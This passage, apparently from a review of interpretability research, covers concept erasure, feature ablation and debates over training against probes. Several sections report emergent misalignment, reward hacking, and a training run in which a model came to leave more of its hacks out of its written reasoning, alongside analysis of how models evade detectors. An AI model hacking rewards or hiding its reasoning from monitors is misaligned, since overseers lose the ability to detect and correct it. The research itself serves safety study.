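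In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) erased attributes from four vision models' representations of celebrity faces, then tested how well classifiers could recover them. On the images used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier's AUC was exactly 0.5, as the theory guarantees. On new images, linear classifiers averaged 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the model, while small neural networks averaged 0.86 to 0.90. The representations would therefore have passed a linear check while still containing most of the information about the erased attributes.

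Erasure also causes problems when the unwanted concept correlates with the diagnosis. In X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, 88% of the images with a chest drain showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a score depends only on the diagnosis and is d points higher for a collapsed lung. Its average is then 0.77d higher for images with a drain, because more of them show the disease. Linear erasure forces this difference to zero. Either d is zero and the score is useless, or the score must depend on the drain even among images with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that this is true of every linear score when the concept and the diagnosis are associated.

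In their experiment, LEACE reduced a linear classifier's AUC for collapsed lung from 0.907 to 0.731. Performance fell most for patients with drains. The classifier's AUC for telling collapsed lungs from X-rays with neither the disease nor a drain was 0.81 for untreated patients but only 0.61 for treated ones. Yet drains remained detectable among images with the same diagnosis, with an AUC of 0.771, down from 0.870 before erasure.

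He and colleagues did better by equalising the averages separately within each diagnosis. This gave an AUC of 0.865 for collapsed lung, and the drain was no easier to detect than after LEACE. "Ignore the drain" should therefore mean that a drain makes no difference between patients with the same diagnosis, not that people with and without drains must get the same average score. An older method for medical images, which subtracts the overall average difference from every image with a drain, made drains easier to detect within each diagnosis than before.

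The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) replaced the activations at the position of a visual cue with activations from a matching image without the cue. This undid most of the cue's effect on the prediction in early layers but little of it in later layers, because the cue's influence had by then spread to other positions.

### A concept that nobody can see

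Race is a named concept with labels available, but nobody can say what makes it visible to a network in medical images. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict from scans whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White, which radiologists generally consider impossible.

The networks identified Black patients with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99 on three large collections of chest X-rays. The AUC was still 0.96 to 0.98 when a network was trained on one collection and tested on another, so practices specific to one hospital are unlikely to explain the result. Networks that distinguished only Black from White patients scored up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

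Gichoya and colleagues tested the obvious explanations. For most of them, they predicted race from the suspected clue alone:

| Suspected clue | AUC from the clue alone |
|---|---|
| Body-mass index | 0.55 |
| Breast density and age (mammograms) | 0.61 |
| Diagnoses | 0.61 at most |
| Age, sex, disease and body build combined | 0.65 at most |

None comes close to the networks' scores. Bone density was another candidate, but removing the information in the brightest parts of the X-rays left the AUC at 0.94 to 0.96. Networks trained on images from only one hospital or one type of machine also did well.

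Disease is harder to rule out completely. A network trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups had an AUC of only 0.75, but the usual network had an AUC of 0.94 for patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Gichoya and colleagues also accept that a combination of clues may be partly responsible. An earlier study of 1,296 X-rays found an AUC of 0.66, which they suggest may be due to how its network was trained.

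They then tried to locate the information within the image. Removing any one of nine squares from each X-ray made little difference, and in most cases a single square was almost as good as the whole image. The AUC stayed above 0.95 when they shrank the images to 160 by 160 pixels, and it was better than chance even at 4 by 4. Filtering out everything but the finest detail left images that the radiologists on the team could not recognise as X-rays, yet networks could still predict race from them. Covering the regions that heat maps highlighted lowered the AUC, but never below 0.67.

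This is an extreme case of the substitute problem, because a mask would have to cover nearly everything. Gichoya and colleagues conclude that selectively removing racial information from medical images could be impossible, and recommend checking models for unequal results instead. Their experiments show that networks can recognise race, but not that networks trained to diagnose disease use it. The researchers suspect that these networks do, because earlier studies found different error rates for different racial groups.

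Wang, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Drop the shortcuts*, tried to make race harder to recognise without locating it. They rotated, slanted, shrank and warped chest X-rays at random before training. These are the AUCs for networks trained to recognise demographic groups:

| Group | Original images | Distorted images |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.937 | 0.712 |
| Black | 0.954 | 0.826 |
| White | 0.950 | 0.821 |
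| Aged 60–80 | 0.795 | 0.581 |
| Sex | 0.992 | 0.986 |

Distortion made race much harder to recognise, though far from impossible, and barely affected recognition of sex. The AUC for detecting disease fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724.

Fairness also improved only slightly. The average gap in error rates fell from 5.5 to 5.2 percentage points between racial groups and from 2.7 to 2.1 between the sexes, and both changes are well within the margin of error. The relative improvement was larger for sex, even though the networks could still recognise it almost perfectly, so making a group harder to recognise may not be what narrows the gap. In brain scans, distortion reduced the AUC for recognising sex from 0.856 to 0.555 and the gap in error rates from 25.8 to 17.8 points, but the test set had only 243 images.

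Some invisible clues may be confined to part of the image. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, look for them by comparing three networks: the suspect network, one trained for the same task on data balanced by sex, and one trained to recognise sex. They rank the regions of the image by how much each network relies on them. If the suspect network relies more than the balanced one on the regions that reveal sex, those regions probably contain the shortcut. Weakening them when the network is in use improved accuracy for the worst-off group. Nobody has to see the clue, but the method needs sex labels and balanced training data. Weakening a few regions is also unlikely to help with a clue like race that almost every part of the image contains.

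## Can the feedback be given on a language model's internal features?

Masking requires someone to locate the clue in the input, and LEACE requires examples labelled with the unwanted concept. A sparse autoencoder can avoid both requirements by letting a person inspect the internal features that influence the answer and say which ones the model should not use. This feedback restricts the model's computation rather than its input, so the shortcut stays in the text or image, but the features that carry it can no longer affect the output.

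### Judging features one by one

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced a method of this kind called SHIFT, short for "sparse human-interpretable feature trimming". They tested it on a classifier that uses short biographies to tell professors from nurses. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly. The test data had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

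The classifier was a single linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. SHIFT corrects it in four steps:

1. Find the internal features with the largest effect on the classifier's answers.
2. Have a person judge whether each of these features is relevant to the task.
3. Ablate the irrelevant ones by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the linear layer on the same biased biographies, with those features still at zero.

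In the first step, a feature's effect is the change in the classifier's loss when the feature is set to zero. Testing every feature separately would take too long, because each autoencoder has 64 times as many features as there are numbers in the activations. Marks and colleagues instead estimate the effect from gradients. If a feature has strength a and the loss has gradient g with respect to it, setting the feature to zero changes the loss by about −a·g. For example, a strength of 2 and a gradient of −0.3 give an estimated increase of 0.6, which means the classifier relies on the feature. A gradient at one point can be misleading, as it was for the gradient penalty, so they use gradients at ten points between the feature's actual strength and zero.

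This search produced 67 features. For each one, the researchers looked at the texts that activated it most and the words whose probability changed when they ablated it. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women.

The table shows accuracy on the balanced test data. The worst group is whichever of the four combinations of gender and profession has the lowest accuracy. Marks and colleagues later repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters.

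| Method | Pythia, overall | Pythia, worst group | Gemma, overall | Gemma, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.9% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 18.2% |
| Ablating random features | 61.8% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 18.0% |
| SHIFT without retraining | 88.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 92.9% |
| Ablating features chosen with balanced data | 88.5% | 62.9% | 80.8% | 56.7% |
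| Ablating neurons chosen with balanced data | 75.5% | 41.5% | 65.1% | 5.6% |
| Training on balanced data | 93.0% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 93.1% |

On Pythia, SHIFT with retraining did as well overall as a classifier trained on balanced data, which SHIFT never used. It reduced how often the answers of the classifier it corrected matched the person's gender from 87.4% to 52.0%, where 50% is chance.

The human judgements were about as good as a choice made with the hidden data. When the researchers used that data, the balanced biographies, to pick the 55 features that did most to reveal gender, overall accuracy was the same 88.5% and accuracy on the worst group was lower. Individual neurons did not work well in place of features. Hardly any had a meaning that a person could judge, so Marks and colleagues gave up on human review and picked neurons with the balanced data. The neurons that revealed gender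 also helped to identify the profession, and on Gemma, ablating them made the classifier worse than no correction.

The Gemma test shows that the method can transfer to a larger model, but also that the last step, retraining, matters much more there. The researchers judged 43 of 46 features to be irrelevant. Ablating them removed nearly all the influence of gender, but also much of what the classifier needed to recognise professions, and accuracy reached only 76.0%. Retraining on the biased biographies raised it to 95.0%. The classifier didn't learn to use gender again, because the features that carried gender were still set to zero.

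Concept bottleneck probing, a simpler method, describes each biography by its similarity to a list of named concepts and trains a classifier on those similarities alone. It also did better on the larger model, scoring 83.3% on Pythia and 90.2% on Gemma, so SHIFT's lead shrank from about ten points to five. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extends the biography test to Gemma-2-9B with a method that needs fewer features and much less computing time than SHIFT.

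Marks and colleagues point out that SHIFT doesn't require anyone to know the shortcut in advance. Their experiment doesn't test this fully, because they judged the features themselves after choosing the shortcut. Someone who had never thought about gender might have found it harder to decide which features were irrelevant. Autoencoders also miss part of the activations (between 1% and 15% of the variance on Pythia), and a person can't judge the missing part.

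### Would a list of words have done as well?

The biography test may be too easy to show that feedback on internal features is worth the effort. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues this from two experiments on Pythia.

Ten of the 55 ablated features come from the embedding, the stage where a model converts each word or part of a word into numbers regardless of context. Ablating only these ten gave 85.6% accuracy, compared with 88.5% for all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84%, and accuracy on the worst group fell to 58.5%. Much of SHIFT's success therefore came from features that do little more than detect particular words.

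The second experiment used no autoencoder. It deleted pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trained a classifier on what was left. The classifier reached 93.7% overall and 89.2% on the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. It used activations from an earlier layer than SHIFT did, and at SHIFT's layer the same deletion gave only 86.5%. Still, anyone free to choose the layer could have solved this problem by deleting a short list of words.

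The post criticises the test and not the method. A better test would have a shortcut that no list of words could cover. For example, a reward model should favour answers that are correct, but it can learn to favour answers that flatter the user. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) go a little further in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* by adding Amazon reviews, which have both a product category and a rating, but individual words probably reveal a product's category too. They also use an AI model in place of the human judge, and find that a single autoencoder of a newer design can replace the many that Marks and colleagues spread through the network.

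### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

SHIFT disables a shortcut after the classifier has learned it, so the ablation has to stay in place for as long as anyone uses the classifier. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called CAFT, which ablates the unwanted features during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset.

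Their main test concerns emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour far outside that task. For instance, a language model fine-tuned to write code with security flaws can also start giving harmful answers to general questions, such as recommending self-harm. The training examples contain only code, so they don't determine whether the model should become malicious in general or just write insecure code.

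CAFT first needs directions in activation space that represent the unwanted concepts. kh4dien and colleagues find them in two ways. One is to fine-tune a model normally, record how its activations differ from the original model's, and use principal component analysis to find the directions along which these differences vary most. The other is to use the features of a sparse autoencoder. In both cases, a person looks at the texts that score highest or lowest on each direction and picks out the unwanted directions. For the insecure code, some of these responded to text about crime, violence or secrets. The search uses only the training data and the fine-tuned model's responses to generic prompts, so nobody needs examples of the bad behaviour.

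The researchers then fine-tune the original model again, this time removing the unwanted directions from its activations:

h′ = h − VVᵀh

Here h is the list of activations, and the columns of V are the unwanted directions, which have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The product Vᵀh measures how strongly each direction is present, and multiplying by V turns those measurements back into a vector that can be subtracted from h. With only two activations, h = (3, 4), and one unwanted direction, V = (1, 0), this gives:

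- Vᵀh = 3·1 + 4·0 = 3
- VVᵀh = (3, 0)
- h′ = (3, 4) − (3, 0) = (0, 4)

The projection also applies to the gradients that training sends back through the network. A gradient of (2, 5) at this layer becomes (0, 5), so it doesn't push earlier layers to produce more or less of the unwanted direction here.

The ablation applies only during fine-tuning, and afterwards the model runs with all its activations intact. The earlier two-feature model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with x₂ as the shortcut, shows why this can work. Removing x₂ during training leaves only w₁x₁, so w₁ has to become 1 and w₂ stays at its starting value. If that value is 0, the shortcut has no effect even when x₂ is restored.

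Ablating a feature during fine-tuning can stop a model from learning to use it, but doesn't undo any use the model had already learned. In the same example, suppose the original model already gave the shortcut a weight of 0.3, and there is no weight decay. Fine-tuning again moves w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ at 0.3. After the ablation ends, the output for x₁ = 1 is 1.3 if the shortcut agrees and 0.7 if it reverses.

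### What concept ablation achieved

In tests of emergent misalignment, CAFT with principal components reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B. Both models still learned to write insecure code. The 2026 version of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports a tenfold reduction overall, with no loss of performance on data like the training data.

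In theory, CAFT could have reduced misalignment just by making the model learn less from the fine-tuning. kh4dien and colleagues tested this by training other models on fewer examples of insecure code. The CAFT models were much less misaligned than these models when both were equally skilled at writing insecure code. The human judgements also mattered. Ablating the directions that a person had picked reduced misalignment more than ablating random directions or the highest-ranked ones without checking what they meant.

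The other two tasks used multiple-choice questions in which a shortcut gave the right answer in every training example and the wrong answer in every test example. In one, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, regardless of which gender people associate with the profession in the sentence. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different subjects, such as sport and grammar, each with its own set of answers, and the model had to answer one question and ignore the other.

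After ordinary fine-tuning, models failed the pronoun task and most versions of the two-question task. In some cases CAFT raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. An earlier workshop paper on the method, *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, reported 13 successes in 17 cases across these two tasks, significantly more than with random ablation. Autoencoder features worked better than principal components on these tasks but worse for emergent misalignment, so a developer can't tell in advance which to use.

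One of the failures involved a question about subject–verb agreement paired with a question about pronouns. kh4dien and colleagues had trouble finding features that belonged to only one of the two. The method works only if the model's features separate what people want from what they don't. The researchers also warn that a model may get around the projection or learn another unwanted behaviour that nobody thought to ablate, which is the substitute problem again.

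Reading through the candidate directions takes a lot of work, and automated reading was less accurate. kh4dien and colleagues accept that a simpler remedy, adding examples of good behaviour, would probably work better against emergent misalignment. They intend CAFT for cases where developers can't do this, for instance because a model behaves well whenever they test it.

Stopping training early is another option that takes little work. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on insecure code for 40 steps, with regular checks along the way. On average, they had learned 93% of the task before any emergent misalignment appeared. According to the paper, CAFT strikes a better balance between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, but it requires interpretability work for every new model. For many developers, giving up about 7% of the skill may be better than doing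 that work, although stopping early requires a test that detects the misalignment.

### Penalties and vaccines

Developers can also discourage a feature without removing it. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) adds a penalty to the loss when fine-tuning strengthens features linked to misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu find these features by comparing a model before and after it becomes misaligned, then test which ones control the behaviour. Adding a feature's direction to the original model's activations should make that model more misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned model's activations should make that model less misaligned. They keep the 20 features with the most reliable effects.

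For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

max(0, z − z₀)²

where z is the feature's strength in the model during fine-tuning and z₀ is its strength in a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. If z₀ is 2 and z rises to 5, the penalty is 9. If z falls to 1, there is no penalty. For features that fall with misalignment, z and z₀ swap places. Unlike CAFT, this leaves the model free to use the features as much as it did before.

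Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to give bad financial advice, with and without a penalty on 20 of its internal features. Without the penalty, 40% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with none before fine-tuning. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong one reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of answers were then incoherent. They reused the same 20 features while fine-tuning on six other kinds of bad advice or insecure code. At a well-chosen strength, misaligned answers fell by 93% on average, incoherent answers rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the intended task fell by 4.14%. Penalising random features instead didn't work.

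After several passes through the training data, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. Freezing all the layers after the penalised one did not prevent this, so the return did not depend on changes in those layers. Replacing the penalised layer's activations with the original model's as the model generated each word eliminated the misalignment. The harmful signal was therefore still passing through the penalised layer, but in a form that the 20 features didn't cover. A new search found other features in that layer that could control misalignment, and penalising both sets kept misalignment lower.

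The substitutes for a banned internal feature are also inside the network, and further training seems to strengthen them. A list of banned features that works after one pass through the data may therefore be incomplete after five passes.

Preventative steering, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2025, does the opposite of CAFT by adding the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. The direction is a persona vector, which represents a character trait in activation space. Suppose the training data would normally push the model's activations 2 units towards the unwanted trait. If the developers add those 2 units themselves, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to produce them, and the trait disappears when they stop adding the direction after training. Learning the direction is therefore unnecessary, whereas under CAFT it wouldn't help the model fit the data. A commenter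 on kh4dien and colleagues' post found it odd that opposite interventions have similar results. In tests by Ustaomeroglu and Qu, their own penalty reduced misalignment more than preventative steering did for the same performance on the intended task, but they didn't test CAFT in the comparison. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) concludes that no method had yet prevented emergent misalignment robustly without considerable downsides.

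### One feature is rarely decisive

All the successes above came from ablating or penalising a group of features. A single feature may matter little, as a study of an image classifier shows. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) trained a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on its activations. Sharma chose eight features that seemed to represent recognisable things, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, and tested each one at the 50 places in the test images where it was most active.

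| Intervention | Average drop in the correct aircraft's score | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressing the feature at its strongest location | 0.007 | 0% |
| Suppressing the feature across the whole image | 0.098 | 0% |
| Blurring the area around that location | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blurring a random area of the same size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

Suppressing a feature never changed the prediction, even when Sharma removed it from the whole image. Blurring the part of the image where the feature was active changed more than a fifth of the predictions. So the features pointed to parts of the image that mattered, but the network's evidence from those parts was spread over many features.

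The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the blurred area covers up to nine of the 49 squares in the network's grid and so removes much more than one landing gear. The features also did not exactly match their names. The one for landing gear sometimes responded to engines, and its 50 strongest responses were all to the Boeing 737. The study covers only eight hand-picked features in one network.

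Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who gives feedback one feature at a time, because an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the network ignores the feature. The same was true of Alavi's eight artificial shortcuts. SHIFT avoids this problem by ablating dozens of features together, but on Gemma this also damaged the classifier's ability to recognise professions.

### Models that are unusually easy to read

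CAFT depends on someone recognising the unwanted directions, which may have been easier than usual with the models in these experiments. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models that had been fine-tuned on narrow material, such as risky financial advice or false facts about baking cakes. Six of them showed emergent misalignment.

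Minder and colleagues fed each model ordinary web text unrelated to its fine-tuning. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's, averaged the differences over 10,000 texts at each of the first five token positions, and translated these averages into words. For the model with false beliefs about cakes, the words included "Culinary". Across the types of model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning. Adding the average difference to a model's activations while it answered unrelated questions made it write text like its fine-tuning data.

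They then asked an AI agent to work out what each model had been fine-tuned for. With these clues and five questions to the models, the agent identified the general purpose in 91% of cases. Without the clues, it succeeded in only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The explanation seems to be overfitting. If every training example is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cakes" whatever the input. When Minder and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned activations along this direction with the original ones, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data, but two of the three they tested did better on general text.

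The same method detected little or nothing after chat tuning, the general training that turns a language model into an assistant, and only faint traces after fine-tuning on more varied specialist data. One of CAFT's two ways of finding unwanted directions also starts from the difference between a model before and after narrow fine-tuning. The results on insecure code may therefore overstate how easily people could find unwanted directions after ordinary training, which teaches a model thousands of different things at once.

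CAFT was also not very good at removing the traces. Minder and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on false facts while projecting out the five average differences they had found. The traces became somewhat weaker but remained substantial, and judging by the agent's performance, the ablation helped in only one of the three models. This shows that projecting out a direction during training may not keep the corresponding information out of the finished model. The result is compatible with the reduction in misalignment, because a model can carry a readable trace of its training topic without behaving harmfully.

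Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data worked better. When half the data was unrelated text, the agent could no longer reliably identify the topic for the models trained on false facts, although some of those models also learned the facts less well. For emergent misalignment, adding ordinary conversations weakened the traces, but the misaligned behaviour persisted. Models trained on such mixtures would be a harder test for CAFT, because the behaviour still has to be prevented and the directions behind it are probably harder to recognise.

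## Does a penalised model stop using a feature or only stop showing it?

Developers can try to stop a model from using an internal feature in two ways. They can choose a direction in advance and project it out of the activations during training, as in concept ablation fine-tuning. Or they can run a detector during training and lower the reward or raise the loss whenever it finds the feature. The detector is often a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's activations whether a concept is present.

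A low score from the detector can mean either that the model has stopped using the feature or that it still uses the feature in a form the detector doesn't pick up.

### Two routes to a low score

A small change to the earlier two-feature model shows the problem. The correct answer is x₀, and the shortcut x₁ equals x₀ in every training case. The model now carries the shortcut to its output along two internal directions, with strengths a and b:

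f = w·x₀ + (a + b)·x₁

At the start, a is 1 and the other two are zero, so the model relies entirely on the shortcut. A probe reads only the first direction. When both features are 1, the squared error plus a penalty on the probe's score is

(w + a + b − 1)² + λa²

This is zero whenever a = 0 and w + b = 1. The probe's score is then zero whether the model has dropped the shortcut (w = 1) or relies on it as much as before, but along the other direction (b = 1). Ordinary training, which adjusts the weights in small steps, raises w and b equally, so both end up at 0.5. If the shortcut then reverses, the model outputs 0 instead of 1.

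Projecting out the first direction also leaves w and b at 0.5, but a stays at 1 because the projection stops it from influencing the loss. A probe that reads the activations before the projection therefore still finds the shortcut. The penalty pushes a to zero, so the probe finds nothing, even though the shortcut still has a weight of 0.5.

When the training data contain no legitimate way to reach the answer, w stays at zero and the whole shortcut moves to the second direction under either method. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, gives the example of a model trained on maths solutions written in a pirate's voice, whose developers want it to learn only the maths. Projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model can't predict the text without pirate talk, so it finds another way to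 represent pirate talk. Insecure code is an easier case for concept ablation because a model can learn to write it without becoming malicious in general.

The same substitution seems to have happened in a real language model, where misalignment returned through features that Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty didn't cover.

Reinforcement learning, which many developers use to train language models, changes how a model might learn to hide a feature it still uses. Training scores the model's outputs and makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the detector only contributes to the score, no gradient passes through it to indicate which activations to change, so the model has to find a way to evade the detector by chance before training can reinforce it. In experiments, models trained against detectors have learned to evade them, but how easily this happens depends on the set-up.

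### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case in which the detector had access to a model's written reasoning. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour such as reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Google penalised reward hacking in a small training run that was not part of any released model, and accidentally applied the penalty to the written reasoning too.

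According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of its hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% overstates how much went unmentioned. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the signs of them, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, with unmentioned hacks rising from about 11 to 46 and mentioned ones falling only from 89 to 80. The model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks, though perhaps more briefly or in less obvious words. Even so, a developer who looked only at the vocabulary would have concluded that hacking fell by more than half, when it probably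 increased.

The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. This comparison covers mentions of hacking, not how much the model hacked, so it doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise. Hacking can increase during training simply because it earns reward.

Dragan and Popa use the accident to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The implications for penalties on activations are less clear. A model can leave a sentence out of its reasoning and still do what the sentence described, because much of its computation never appears in the text. But if a feature influences the answer, something in the activations has to vary with it, and a better probe might find it.

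In another respect, activations are easier to change. A penalty on text reaches the model as a score, but gradients sent through a probe specify how to adjust the model's weights to lower the probe's output. One small run with a penalty on text can't show which of these effects matters more.

### Using probes as a source of reward

The best evidence on the other side comes from a system that reduces hallucinations, which are false claims that a language model presents as fact. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters. Checking a long answer for false claims usually takes a person or a larger model with web search, which is too expensive to do at every step of training. But a model's activations often contain information about whether a claim is true even when the model states it confidently.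 Prasad and colleagues used that information as the reward, in four steps:

1. One probe finds the factual claims in an answer, and a second estimates whether each is a hallucination.
2. If the second probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to keep it, retract it or correct it.
3. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write retractions and corrections that score well.

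The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model, check claims, retractions and corrections, using web search for the facts, and then trained the probes to predict its verdicts. Calculating the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,818, compared with an estimated $344,064 if Gemini had judged every attempt.

Prasad and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original Gemma to run the probes that set the reward. The copy processes the text that the model in training writes, and the probes read the copy's activations. This choice is important because the model can't change its reward by rearranging its own activations without changing its text. It could still find wording that misleads the copy, so the reward also depends on whether the text is legible and on topic.

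Hallucinations fell by 58% when the model ran together with the probes and the system picked the best of 32 attempts at each retraction or correction. The reduction has three parts:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims unaided | 10 |
| Inserting retractions and corrections makes the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
| Retractions and corrections deal with individual false claims | 13 |

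Only the first is a change in what the model does by itself. Much of the second doesn't need the training. According to Goodfire's *Features as Rewards*, a shorter account of the same work, inserting the untrained model's own retractions and corrections gave a reduction of 24.9 points. The probes also caught only 56% of the trained model's hallucinations, and the model handled 42% of those badly.

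### Did the probes still work?

Prasad and colleagues ran several checks to rule out that the model had merely learned to fool the probes. Gemini judged the final answers using web search, so a false correction that fooled the probes would normally have counted as a failure. The share of successful corrections and retractions rose during training. The trained model made an average of 63.4 checkable claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it had not simply become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's answer 50.9% of the time, so overall quality seems to have stayed about the same. These checks are not fully independent, because Gemini also provided the labels for the probes.

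They then tested whether the reward probes could still read the trained model. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 retractions or corrections and used the probes to pick the best, once with the frozen copy's activations and once with the trained model's. The success rates were practically the same, whereas probes that could no longer read the trained model would have made worse choices. The test used only one training run.

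This is good evidence that the training did not spoil the probes, but the frozen copy made that result more likely. Nothing in the reward favoured activations that the probes couldn't read. The result therefore doesn't show that a probe would stay accurate if developers ran it on the model being trained and rewarded low scores. Goodfire accepts that simple versions of training against a probe teach the model to evade the probe.

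The feedback also differed from a ban because it rewarded good corrections, and the researchers never trained the model for or against the probes that detect hallucinations. About 85% of the claims these probes flagged in the trained model's answers were hallucinations. Training a model directly to avoid triggering the probes would be a harder test.

The task may also have been favourable, because Gemma already had information about which claims were doubtful and could earn reward by acting on it. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but say that more training could change this. A model that earns reward by using a forbidden feature has more to gain from evasion.

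### Should developers train on a model's internals at all?

Some people who work on AI safety want to keep interpretability out of training altogether, so that it can serve as a test. If developers train a model until a lie detector stops flagging it, the detector's result becomes poor evidence of honesty, just as a score on training data is poor evidence of how a model does on new data.

*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two well-known statements of this view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued in 2022 that training against a detector of unaligned thoughts produces partly better thoughts and partly thoughts that are harder to detect, and wrote that "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called such training "the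 most forbidden technique" in 2025. Mowshowitz's rule is to train only on a model's output, never on how the model produced that output or on what interpretability tools reveal about the model.

Goodfire's answer is to train with some interpretability techniques and test with others. This works only if training against one technique leaves the others accurate, and nobody knows whether it does. In the toy model, a second probe reading the other direction would detect the hidden shortcut. But training might also make a concept harder for every probe to read.

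Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who worked on concept ablation fine-tuning, argues that these are reasons to do the research, but doesn't claim that companies should already train their leading models this way. Nanda argues that some things are much easier to specify in terms of a model's internals than in terms of its behaviour, such as whether it did something for the right reasons or behaved well only because it detected a test. All training also pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of what people want, and Nanda sees no reason in principle why this should be acceptable for behaviour but forbidden for internals.

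Nanda expects the result to depend on what else the model could learn. The intervention has to be extremely robust if the model can do well on the training data only by defeating it. If the model can also do well in an acceptable way, the intervention only has to make the unwanted way less attractive than the acceptable one. In the toy model, these cases correspond to having no legitimate feature available and having one, although the legitimate feature got only half the weight.

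Nanda is more worried about probes that developers keep retraining as the model changes than about frozen ones. Each retrained probe detects the feature wherever it has moved, and the penalty pushes it out again, so the model may end up with no version of it that a probe can read. With a frozen probe, developers may still be able to train a new one afterwards that detects what the first missed. But retraining probably also makes the ban more effective.

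Opinions differ more on whether it helps to use the probe only as a reward. Nanda is less concerned by this than by sending gradients through the probe. One critic expects it to be worse, because gradients through a probe would mostly defeat that particular probe, while reinforcement learning might teach the model to keep its thinking from triggering probes in general. Goodfire's experiment doesn't settle the disagreement, because its reward probes ran on the frozen copy.

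Nanda also questions how much would be lost if training spoiled interpretability tools. Nanda doesn't think any existing lie detector is trustworthy enough to serve as a final test, and companies have only recently begun to use interpretability when they assess new models. This makes the loss smaller today, but anyone who expects the tools to become reliable still has a reason to avoid spoiling them now.

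Another objection is that if this research makes training on internals more profitable, companies may adopt it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Nanda replied that companies would need a strong reason to adopt it, because it would be very difficult to fit into the complex software that trains the leading models. When a commenter pointed out that a probe could contribute to the reward, Nanda agreed that this would be easier, but still expected the disruption to a large training run to discourage companies. Another commenter estimated that the change would take a few days at most. If the method works well, the inconvenience would do little to stop companies from using it.

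### When the loop stays open

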